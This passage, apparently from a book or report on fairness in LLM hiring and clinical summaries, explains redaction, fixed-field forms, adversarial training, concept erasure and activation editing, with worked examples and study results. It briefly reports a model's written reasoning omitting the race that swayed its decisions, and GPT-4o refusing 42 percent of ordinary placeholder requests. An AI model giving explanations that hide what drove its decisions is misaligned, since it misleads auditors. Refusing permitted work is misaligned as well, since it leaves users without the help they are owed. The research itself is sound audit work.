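A component can also pass on a vector. Many systems keep vectors of documents because software can search and compare them quickly. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who aren't allowed to open a patient's notes may still have access to vectors that a model computed from those notes.

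The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays and examined two vectors the model computes from the notes before generating a summary. The last-token vector contains the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and the pooled vector is the average of its activations over the whole prompt. To make race harder to predict from the last-token vector, the team used adversarial training, in which the model is trained to increase the errors of a classifier that predicts race.

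They then trained new classifiers on 20,000 cases and tested them on 2,500 others. Each of five racial groups made up a fifth of the cases, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| What the classifier received | Race predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Last-token vector, ordinary training | 23.0% |
| Last-token vector, adversarial training | 20.3% |
| Pooled vector, same adversarial training | about 32% |
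| Text of the summaries, same adversarial training | 29.9% |
| Text of the summaries in the hospital's own records | 29.8% |

Adversarial training made race almost impossible to predict from the last-token vector, but that vector contained very little information about race to begin with. The pooled vector contained much more, and race remained about as easy to predict from it as before. When Liu and colleagues targeted the pooled vector directly, the best version still let a classifier predict race 30.8 percent of the time on the validation data.

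The pattern was similar for gender, where guessing would be right half the time. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 76.9 to 70.0 percent for the last-token vector, but accuracy for the pooled vector stayed above 99 percent. A vendor that reported only the race result for the last-token vector could make a system appear free of protected information even if it stored the pooled vector.

The classifier could also predict race from the summaries themselves, although fewer than 1 percent of them named a racial group. It probably relied on details such as illnesses, medication and social history, some of which the next doctor needs to know. It could predict race about as well from the human-written summaries, so there is no sign here that the model added any clues to race.

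These percentages measure something different from the German AUCs. Leininger and colleagues assigned names to identical profiles, so all the leakage they found came from the names. Liu and colleagues studied real patients, whose medical histories differ, so even a perfect summary would reveal something about race. An auditor judging a summariser on real files has to compare the leakage from its summaries with the leakage from the relevant facts alone.

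Liu and colleagues also tried telling an untrained version of the model to stay neutral about race. The instruction barely affected what the last-token vector revealed, but it raised the share of summaries containing words such as "race" or "racial identity" from 0.1 percent under the ordinary prompt to 46 percent.

Redacting the summary may not protect Robinson if the hotel's second model also receives a vector of her original letter. The vector may still carry information about her name, dialect and college, which can't be removed by deleting words.

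### Redacting before summarising

The easiest remedy is to reverse the order of the two programs. The hotel redacts the file first, so the second model receives *m*(*ρ*(*x*, *p*)). If the redacted file is the same for Keisha and Emily, the name can't influence the summary. By the data-processing inequality, the summary also can't reveal more about Robinson's race than the redacted file does. Leininger and colleagues similarly advise applicants who write their CVs with a chatbot to leave their names out of the prompt.

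This does not address residual proxies. If the gospel choir is still in the file, the first model could infer from it that Robinson is Black and write a less impressive summary that doesn't mention the choir. Someone who checked the summary for proxies would find fewer than in the file and might conclude that the summariser had made the process fairer, even though the proxy had led it to describe her work less favourably.

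The redactor can cause the same problem if it is a language model that rewrites the file freely. Its input includes the name, which may influence its choice of words. A redactor that can only replace marked passages, like the one Isley and colleagues used, is safer.

Sometimes the summariser needs the protected attribute. Rickman excluded records that mentioned mastectomies or domestic violence, because swapping the person's gender would have changed the situation they described. A council that removed all signs of sex from such records might lose information that matters for someone's care. To keep that information, it would have to let the summariser see those signs and rely on other safeguards.

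### Using fixed fields instead of prose

If the first model has to fill in a form, it can't choose between "Fachkraft" and "Fachmann", and its omissions are easier to spot. A field for recent diagnoses would have been blank or incomplete in the woman's summary, making it obvious that delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 were missing.

A form also carries less information than prose, but this offers little protection by itself. Ten fields with four options each allow 4¹⁰ combinations (about a million), or 20 bits, and one bit is enough to reveal whether someone is a man or a woman. Protection depends more on whether the file determines each entry. Anyone with the file can check "years at a front desk: 7", so a model that enters 7 for Emily and 5 for Keisha when their files list the same experience has made a demonstrable mistake.

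Nobody can check a judgement such as "communication: 3 out of 5" in the same way. The hotel could have the first model copy out the passage that supports each entry, and keep these passages for an auditor. They would help the auditor check facts, but the auditor might still struggle to say whether a letter deserves a 3 or a 4.

Fixed fields work best after redaction, because the name then can't influence any entry and the form limits how the first model can use the remaining proxies. However, the form can leave out an applicant's best evidence.

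### Testing what the second model receives

Liu and colleagues conclude that an organisation should test the exact item it stores or passes on. For the hotel, that means saving and testing everything the second model receives after all deletions, including any vectors. Testing the original file, the unredacted summary or another vector from the same model would not be enough.

An auditor can then run many applications through the first model under different names. To measure leakage, the auditor can train a classifier to guess from each summary which kind of name the application had, as in the German study. To measure whether the differences affect decisions, the auditor can give the summaries to the second model and compare the scores. The second test matters more to Robinson, but the first can reveal a risk that would become serious if the hotel later changed its second model.

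Language models often write a different summary each time, so one run per name isn't enough. Suppose the scores for repeated summaries of one application have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap between two names at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of summaries needed for each name is about

*n* = 2 × 5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² = 98

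Spreading these runs over many applications would be better, since the name may matter for only some of them. The auditor should also count how often an application with each name falls below the interview threshold, because a rare but serious omission may barely change the average.

The result applies to only one version of the first model. If the hotel lets that model see names, it has to repeat the test whenever it replaces or updates the first model, even if the second model stays the same.

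## How can a model be made to ignore a proxy?

The hotel could leave Keisha Robinson's application as she wrote it and try to change the model instead. If it rents GPT, Claude or Gemini over the internet, it can change little except the instructions it sends. A vendor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, can also retrain the model or alter its activations as it runs.

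### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model not to consider an applicant's name, race or sex. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a thorough version of this instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had a model convert 60 American CVs into the standard Japanese format, then asked the five models to score them from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. A female name raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points. When they told the models to disregard names and gender completely, and not to infer gender from a name, the gap was still 0.14 points.

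That small fall was not statistically significant, but the instruction may still have helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect includes a reduction of 0.07 points, about two-fifths of the gap, and the team tried only one wording. Replacing the names with a placeholder made the male and female versions identical and removed nearly the whole gap, but it also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder. The other models gave the two identical versions different scores 17 percent of the time, a rough indication of how noisy such audits are.

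Very small models can react to such instructions much more strangely. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B invented university and job applications, with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. Their bias score is the standard deviation of each application's four decisions (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), averaged across applications and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means race never changed a decision, and the maximum of 50 means the model always accepted two groups and rejected the other two.

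Gemma's bias score in hiring was 8.6. Adding the instruction "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised it to 20.3. Four of the other five wordings of the instruction brought it down to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everybody. LLaMA instead tended to accept almost everybody. An auditor therefore has to check the acceptance rate as well as the bias score, since a model that gives every applicant the same decision is fair by this measure but useless for choosing between them.

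The best evidence about larger models comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which varied the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs of information technology workers. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups. In simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less.

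Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and passages from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those three models for a brief explanation before the answer removed the gaps. The gaps returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged across the four instructions and 15 points with some individual instructions. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

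The passages praising diversity from Meta's careers page don't seem to explain why the models favoured these groups. The gaps were about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, and they also appeared with details from Palantir and a job in Texas.

Part of the increase may be due to lower acceptance rates. In the simple setting, the four open-weight models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the outcome. In the realistic setting, they accepted 40 to 83 percent. Real employers reject most applicants, so the realistic figures matter more to the hotel. Because every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, the study shows that such instructions aren't enough, but not whether they help a little.

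### Written reasoning that leaves out race

The hotel might not catch discrimination by reading a model's explanations of its decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked explanations from the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering, chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender on any of them. One of these CVs described a long military career in information technology and appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but listed the same background among its reasons for rejecting Baker.

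Either explanation would look sensible on its own. Some of the 63 changes may have been random, and in those cases there was no effect of race to report. But random changes would be about as likely to help one group as the other, so they can't account for a 10-point gap. A name can shift a decision without becoming part of the reasoning, so this isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything. The hotel therefore can't replace a correspondence audit with a review of the model's explanations.

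### Training on matched pairs

A vendor that can retrain the model can show it pairs of applications that differ only in a marker, and penalise it when the scores differ. Let *y* be the rating an applicant received in the training data, and *f*(*x*, *p*) the model's score for an application with marker *p* and other contents *x*. The quantity to minimise for each application is

(*f*(*x*, *p*) − *y*)² + *λ* (*f*(*x*, *p*) − *f*(*x*, *p*′))²

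The first part of the total measures the error in the score, and the second measures the effect of changing the marker from *p* to *p*′. The vendor sets the second part's weight, *λ*. Suppose Robinson's rating was 66, *λ* is 1, and the model gives her 61 as Keisha and 68 as Emily. The total for the Keisha version is 5² + 7² = 74. Giving both versions 50 would reduce the second part to zero but raise the total to 16² = 256, so the model can't do well by giving everyone the same score. Giving both versions 66 brings the total to zero.

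The penalty works only for the markers in the pairs. A model trained on pairs of names might learn to ignore "Keisha" but still react to Spelman College or to Robinson's dialect. Label bias makes this more likely, because the first part of the formula still rewards the model for predicting unfair ratings.

Hemamou and Coleman, who worked for the recruitment software company iCIMS, developed a related penalty that needs neither pairs nor records of anyone's race. In *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI* (Hemamou and Coleman, 2022), they minimise

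error in the main task + *λ* *I*(*z*; *t*)

Here *z* is the list of numbers that the model computes from a CV before scoring it, *t* is a shortened embedding of the applicant's name, and *I* is the mutual information between them. If *I* is zero, *z* contains no information about the name or about anything that only the name would reveal. The vendor needs names only during training. The method is useful in countries that restrict the collection of data on ethnicity.

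In tests on 24,000 synthetic CVs with deliberately biased scores and on about 400,000 short biographies, the method led to fairer models. But the penalty may discourage a model from using relevant proxies, such as fluency in Spanish, which tends to go with Hispanic names.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training trains two models against each other. One scores applicants, and the other tries to guess a protected attribute from the first model's activations. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, use it to score CVs with the two-part objective

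error in the score + *λ* *I*(*g*; *h*)

where *g* is the applicant's gender and *h* is a list of activations inside the scoring model. Nobody can calculate *I*(*g*; *h*) exactly, so the opponent provides an estimate. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The opponent learns to guess gender from *h* as accurately as it can.
2. The scoring model learns to predict the ratings while making *h* less useful to the opponent.

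The second step aims to make the opponent's predictions uncertain rather than wrong. If the opponent were wrong 90 percent of the time, anyone could reverse its predictions and be right 90 percent of the time.

Peña and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, using synthetic CVs whose scores contained a deliberate gender bias. They report that their approach stopped the scoring tools from reproducing the bias. They had the original, unbiased scores to compare with. An employer has no such scores, so it would find it harder to tell whether the method had worked.

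The main weakness of adversarial training is that the scoring model learns to hide the protected attribute from one particular opponent, the classifier it was trained against. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial methods as notoriously hard to train, and cites earlier work in which newly trained classifiers of the same design could often still recover the attribute. Liu and colleagues' hospital summaries had a similar problem, since adversarial training on one vector left another almost as revealing as before. A low score for the original opponent is therefore poor evidence of success, and an auditor should train new classifiers to check whether the attribute can still be recovered.

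### Erasing a direction from an embedding

Concept erasure means editing a model's internal representations so that an attribute can no longer be read from them, usually by a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding *x* by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total, *w* · *x*, exceeds some cutoff. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), uses these classifiers to find what to remove:

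1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and take its weights *w*.
2. Replace every embedding *x* with *x* − (*w* · *x* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, which removes the part of *x* that lies along *w*.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

After the second step, *w* · *x* is zero for everybody, which makes that classifier useless, but one with different weights may still work. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of this procedure on embeddings of words with male or female associations. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, which is no better than chance. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, was still right 85 percent of the time.

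*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing just the direction between the two groups' average embeddings protects against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed why the averages matter, proving in *LEACE* that linear predictors of group membership can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

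If the average embeddings are equal across groups, any weighted sum of an embedding's numbers also has the same average in every group. The proof measures error with a convex loss, so predictions spread around an average can never have a lower expected loss than the average itself. Replacing every prediction with the shared average therefore does at least as well, which means no weighted sum can beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor can beat the constant guess by shifting its guess slightly towards the group whose average is closer to the embedding.

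LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For two groups, let *δ* be the difference between their averages, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*]

The fraction measures how far the embedding lies towards one group, allowing for the usual variation, and the formula moves the embedding back by that multiple of *δ*. Both groups' averages then equal *μ* exactly in the data used to calculate the formula, but only approximately for new applicants.

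Whether protection against linear classifiers is enough depends on what happens to the embedding next. If the hotel scores applicants with a weighted sum of the edited numbers, the groups' average scores must be equal, even if their qualifications differ. But a language model passes its activations through dozens more nonlinear layers, which could recover race much as the small neural network recovered gender. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by using neural networks to find what to remove.

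### When equal averages leave race readable

Erasure can also go wrong when the attribute correlates with something the employer needs to know. Suppose half the hotel's White applicants have front-desk experience and 30 percent of its Black applicants do. Each applicant's embedding has two numbers, one for experience (10 or 0) and one for the name (10 for a Black name and 0 for a White one). The average embedding is (5, 0) for White applicants and (3, 10) for Black applicants.

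An eraser now has to find a combination of the two numbers that has the same average in both groups. Apart from rescaling, there is only one:

experience + 0.2 × name

Its average is 5 for White applicants and 3 + 2 = 5 for Black applicants. But experienced applicants now have a value of 12 if they are Black and 10 if they are White, while inexperienced applicants have 2 and 0 respectively. No linear classifier can predict race across all applicants better than a constant guess, but anyone who knows that Robinson has front-desk experience can tell from the 12 that she is Black.

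He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. Suppose race is unreadable among applicants with the same experience, so that experienced applicants of both races have the average embedding *m*₁ and inexperienced ones have *m*₀. If a share *a* of White applicants and a share *b* of Black applicants are experienced, the two races' averages differ by

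(*a* − *b*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Since *a* and *b* differ, this is zero only if *m*₁ equals *m*₀, and then no linear classifier can detect experience either. An employer that wants to keep information about experience must therefore also keep some information about race, either among equally experienced applicants or through experience itself.

He and colleagues adapt LEACE to equalise the averages within each group of similar cases. In the hotel example, this would delete the name and leave experience alone, which seems clearly better. They tested it only on images. In chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost in detecting collapsed lungs, while revealing little more about whether patients had a chest tube. Hiring would be harder, because someone has to decide which applicants are similarly qualified. If that decision relies on past ratings with label bias, the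 edit will preserve the bias.

### Editing activations while the model runs

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the gaps that had survived their anti-bias instructions by editing the activations of four open-weight models. They call the method affine concept editing. For race, it works like this at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group to get *r*_B and *r*_W.
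2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread (its standard deviation), and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *b* = (*r*_B · *u* + *r*_W · *u*)/2.
4. When the model reads a real application, replace every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

They did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and to every word or part of a word.

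A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (8, 6) for Black names and (4, 3) for White names, and both numbers have a spread of 1. The averages differ by (4, 3), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, the Black average is at 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10 and the White average is at 5, so the midpoint is 7.5.

Robinson's application produces the activation (5, 10) under the name Keisha, which lies at 10 along *u*. The edit moves it back by 2.5:

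(5, 10) − 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3, 8.5)

Under the name Emily it produces (1, 7), which lies at 5, so the edit moves it forward by 2.5:

(1, 7) + 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3, 8.5)

The two versions are now identical, so the name can't affect later layers. The edit removes the whole difference only because the names changed the activation exactly along *u*. If Emily's activation had been (2, 6), the edit would have moved it to (3.84, 7.38), and the model could still have distinguished the two versions.

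Dividing by the spread in the second step also means the edit doesn't generally satisfy the LEACE condition. If the second number had a spread of 3, *u* would point in a slightly different direction, and the edit would reduce the distance between the group averages from 5 to about 1.9 instead of to zero. Support for this method therefore comes from experiments, not from Belrose and colleagues' proof.

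In the realistic settings, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically to below 1. It also worked on real CVs, even though the directions came from unrelated synthetic texts.

The edit also reduced the effect of a residual proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although Karvonen and Marks had used names, not colleges, to find the direction for race. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but since the edit was aimed at race, its success suggests that the models were reacting at least partly to race. The edit might therefore also reduce the effect of Robinson's degree from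 Spelman College.

The edit had side effects, which varied a lot between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
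| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers of Black and White candidates, closing a 12-point gap by raising the White rate would lift the average by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have raised interview rates for some other reason. A simpler edit, which set the activations to zero along *u* instead of moving them to the midpoint, made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

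The study covers only Black and White candidates and men and women, so the hotel can't use it to predict what would happen to Asian or Latino applicants. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions. A customer who rents GPT-4o or Claude has no access to the activations, so only the developer could make the edit.

### Whether an edit transfers to a new task

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar idea. Instead of one direction, they looked for a set of 500 directions in Gemma 2B's activations, which have 2,048 numbers each. Let *P* be the operation that keeps only the part of an activation in those directions. They trained *P* so that replacing one applicant's activation *h* with

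*h*′ = (*h* − *Ph*) + *Ph*_other

would change the decision in the same way as giving the applicant the other person's name. This worked up to 85 percent of the time. To debias the model, they replaced *Ph* with its average over many applicants, so that this part no longer differed between races.

The bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. But in admissions, the edit overshot, turning a 12-point advantage for White over Black applicants into a 5-point disadvantage. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

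Nguyen and Tan then tested whether directions found in one setting would work in another. Directions from admissions worked well in hiring, where they lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same admissions details as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. In LLaMA, the directions didn't transfer usefully to any new setting.

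Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from texts unlike the CVs they tested. Their edit may have transferred better because their models were larger, because they edited every layer instead of one, or because removing a single direction is less disruptive than changing 500. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations. A vendor therefore can't assume that an edit will still work after even a change of layout, and has to repeat the audit whenever the prompt changes.

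### Fair decisions with race still inside

Many recent models show little or no gap between Black and White names, even without any edit. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internals of some of these models. They tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3 percent of the applications with White names and 27.1 percent of those with Black names, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

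Inside the model, however, the distance between the average activations for Black and White names grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, the distance was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether this difference could affect decisions by adding multiples of it to the model's activations. When they shifted the middle-layer activations for 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black average, almost all became rejections at the highest strength. Shifting the activations for applications with Black names towards the White average changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were more sensitive, so the pattern depends on the model.

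This is evidence that the models suppress information about race without removing it, but not that race affected any of the original decisions. The strongest push was 40 times the natural difference, far more than changing a name would produce. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race. These changed fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so they pushed the model less. Still, the researchers could also create a racial gap by rewording the prompt or retraining a tiny part of the model, so equal treatment in one audit may not last.

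### Dialect

Activation editing can also reduce bias against African American English, although the evidence doesn't yet extend to hiring. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes tests on six open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared activations for tweets in African American English with those for Standard American English translations, and averaged the differences to get a direction *d* for each layer. They then chose the four layers that seemed to matter most to the models' preference between dialects, and changed each activation *h* in those layers to

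*h*′ = *h* + *βwd*

where *β* is the overall strength and *w* gives more weight to the more important layers. This pushes every text towards African American English, whereas Karvonen and Marks's edit moves both groups to the midpoint.

In the first test, the models chose between two continuations of a text in African American English. The edit made them choose the one in the same dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Retraining a small part of each model raised that rate by only 6 to 12 points, and instructions in the prompt also raised it less than the edit did.

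In another test, closer to what an employer needs, the models labelled both versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A model that ignored dialect would nearly always give both versions the same label. The edit increased agreement by 4 to 14 points, but the models still labelled the two versions differently in 14 to 37 percent of cases. Imperfect translations may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

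Neither this study nor Karvonen and Marks's tested whether editing a direction found from names also reduces the effect of dialect on hiring decisions. It may not, because the post-training that Hofmann and colleagues studied seemed to improve the response to explicit mentions of race but not to dialect. A vendor that builds its edit from names should also test it on pairs of letters that differ only in dialect, such as one with "I been running this desk since 2019" and one with "I have been running this desk since 2019".

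## How do the approaches compare on the same applications?

Most of the studies described so far test only one defence each, and they use different applications and measures, so it is hard to tell which defence works better. Isley and colleagues compared several defences on the same 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They knew exactly how unfair their training data were because they had added the unfairness themselves.

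The programme's admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth and made a second set with label bias by raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by a random amount averaging *b* points. They trained models on the biased scores, admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predictions, and looked up the true scores of those admitted. They repeated the experiment with values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

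The basic model turned each applicant's documents into embeddings, about a thousand numbers in all, and predicted scores from them using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. When *b* was 2.5, the model admitted almost no women. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of better qualified women.

### How label bias reaches a prediction

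Let *π* be the probability that an applicant is a man, judging only from the embedding. On average, a man's training score is *b* points too high and a woman's is *b* points too low. A model that predicts the biased scores as well as possible will therefore predict

true score estimated from the embedding + *bπ* − *b*(1 − *π*)

The added part equals *b*(2*π* − 1). It adds *b* points to an application that is certainly from a man, subtracts *b* points from one that is certainly from a woman, and doesn't change one that is equally likely to be from either.

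Now suppose an auditor changes the name, pronouns and other markers in an application from female to male. If *π* rises by some amount, the added part rises by 2*b* times that amount. Averaging over all applicants gives

measured bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × encoding strength

Measured bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. Baseline bias is the same gap in a model trained on the true scores, and encoding strength is the average rise in *π*. Isley and colleagues estimate a baseline of −0.64 and an encoding strength of 0.91, which gives these results:

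| Average advantage added for men (*b*) | Calculation | Measured bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 1 | −0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | −0.64 + 2 × 2.5 × 0.91 | 3.91 |

A gap of nearly four points is very large on this scale. The gaps the team measured in its trained models matched the formula almost exactly. The baseline is the least certain number, with a margin of error of 0.56. The estimates in the first version of the study, −0.67 and 0.912, give nearly the same totals.

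The formula assumes that the bias depends only on an applicant's gender, so it would not apply if admissions officers had marked down only the women who mentioned children.

Encoding strength can also distinguish between models that seem almost equally risky by AUC, the leakage measure used in most audits. When the team switched to another embedding model, a classifier's AUC for predicting gender fell only from 0.996 to 0.982, but encoding strength fell from 0.91 to 0.67. The second model would therefore pass on about a quarter less of the label bias.

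### Why redacted files pass the swap test and still carry bias

After redaction, these applications still contained enough proxies for a classifier to predict gender with an AUC of 0.81. Even so, a model that reads only the redacted files is certain to pass a correspondence audit that varies only the markers the redactor removes.

Both facts follow from the expression *b*(2*π* − 1). If a woman's redacted file mentions ballet and nursing and implies an 80 percent chance that the applicant is a woman, *π* is 0.2. With *b* at 2.5, the model subtracts 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 points from her score. An equally good man whose file implies an 80 percent chance that he is a man gains 1.5 points, which puts him three points ahead of her.

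If an auditor changes "she" to "he" in the woman's application, the redactor removes the pronoun either way, so both versions lose 1.5 points and the auditor finds no bias. The pronoun has no effect, but the woman still loses points because her file resembles other women's files. If the hotel's past managers underrated Black applicants, the hotel could similarly train a model that takes points off Keisha Robinson's application for the gospel choir.

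### Averaging the two versions

Another way to pass a swap test is to score both versions of an application and take the average. If Robinson's application gets 61 under the name Keisha and 68 under the name Emily, she receives 64.5 under either name. Isley and colleagues call this marginalization. It is closer to in-model debiasing than to isolation, because the model sees the markers and averaging corrects its scores afterwards.

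Averaging generally selected better classes than redaction did, probably because it leaves "she" in the training files. A model trained on both "she" and "ballet" can link the unfairly low scores to "she", which predicts them much better, and averaging then cancels the effect of "she". Redaction removes "she" before training, so the model links the low scores to "ballet" instead, and no later step corrects this.

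We can use the formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose changing the markers moves *π* by 0.91 for a particular applicant, the average in this study. Both values of *π* lie between 0 and 1, so their midpoint must lie between 0.455 and 0.545. If the two versions are weighted equally, label bias can shift the averaged score by at most 0.09*b*, or about 0.23 points when *b* is 2.5, compared with the 1.5 points lost by the woman with the redacted file.

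But averaging introduced another problem. Even when *b* was zero, the basic model gave female versions slightly higher scores than male ones. The gap didn't seem to come from the admissions officers, who scored men 0.17 points higher than women with similar qualifications (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Isley and colleagues conclude that it came from the embeddings. Perhaps the embeddings missed some of the women's strengths, and the model used gender to compensate.

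Averaging removed this advantage for women without supplying the missing information. It therefore admitted substantially fewer women, and a weaker class, than the best method in the study. A zero gap in a swap test is the right target only if the rest of the model's input describes both groups equally well.

### Scoring applications against a rubric

The best method replaced the embeddings with a rubric, a list of what admissions officers look for. A language model read each document and filled in 396 measures in total, 335 from transcripts (such as the grade in microeconomics), 39 from references, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. Ridge regression then learned from the biased scores how much weight to give each measure.

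This is isolation by an approved list. The decision component is a regression that receives the measures and some other structured data, but no demographic details or original text. A mention of ballet can't affect a prediction unless it changes one of those inputs.

A classifier could predict gender from the rubric data with an AUC of only 0.62. Measured bias stayed near zero however large an advantage the team gave men, and the rubric models admitted the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes of any method. The team found the same pattern with two other kinds of statistical model and when they gave the advantage to White applicants instead of men, although in that case they had no swapped files to measure bias directly.

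Adding the embeddings back to the rubric made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the true scores. The officers had based the true scores almost entirely on things in the rubric, so the embeddings mostly helped the model predict who had received the unfair bonus. An employer that has only biased ratings could test accuracy only against those ratings, so it would choose the model that is worse at predicting the true scores.

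### How far to trust the rubric result

The audit's design partly explains the near-zero bias. The team changed signs of gender in essays, CVs and references but not in transcripts, because the versions used contained no names or mentions of gender. So 335 of the 396 measures could not have changed. Most of the other 61 changed very little, but some shifted detectably with the applicant's apparent gender, so the language model that filled in the rubric was affected by gender in a few places. Filling in the rubric from redacted files would prevent this, at least for the markers that the redactor removes.

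The test of quality also gave the rubric an advantage. The team built the rubric from the officers' own scoring guide and revised it after finding cases where its predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements. The team then treated the officers' scores as the correct answers. A rubric made this way ought to predict those scores well, whether or not the scores measure who will be a good student.

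To check this, Isley and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first-year grades of students who had enrolled in 2024, again adding an artificial advantage for men. The students picked by the rubric models still had better grades than those picked by the embedding models. This is much better evidence of quality, although it covers only people the programme had already admitted. When the team judged the original admitted classes by previous grades and standardised test scores, the rubric models did well but were not always best.

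The rubric offers less protection when label bias favours something on the approved list. In another test, the team raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric models still passed the swap test and admitted more women than the embedding models. But the rubric records each applicant's subject, so the models learned to overvalue those three. As the artificial advantage grew, the quality of the class they admitted declined and eventually fell below that of the embedding models' class. The test was severe because the team deliberately set no limit on the weight the models could give the three subjects.

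All these results come from one programme, in which researchers added bias using a simple rule. Real label bias may be harder to remove because it might not follow a rule that anyone could write down. For example, a manager might be unfair only to applicants with career gaps, or only when tired.

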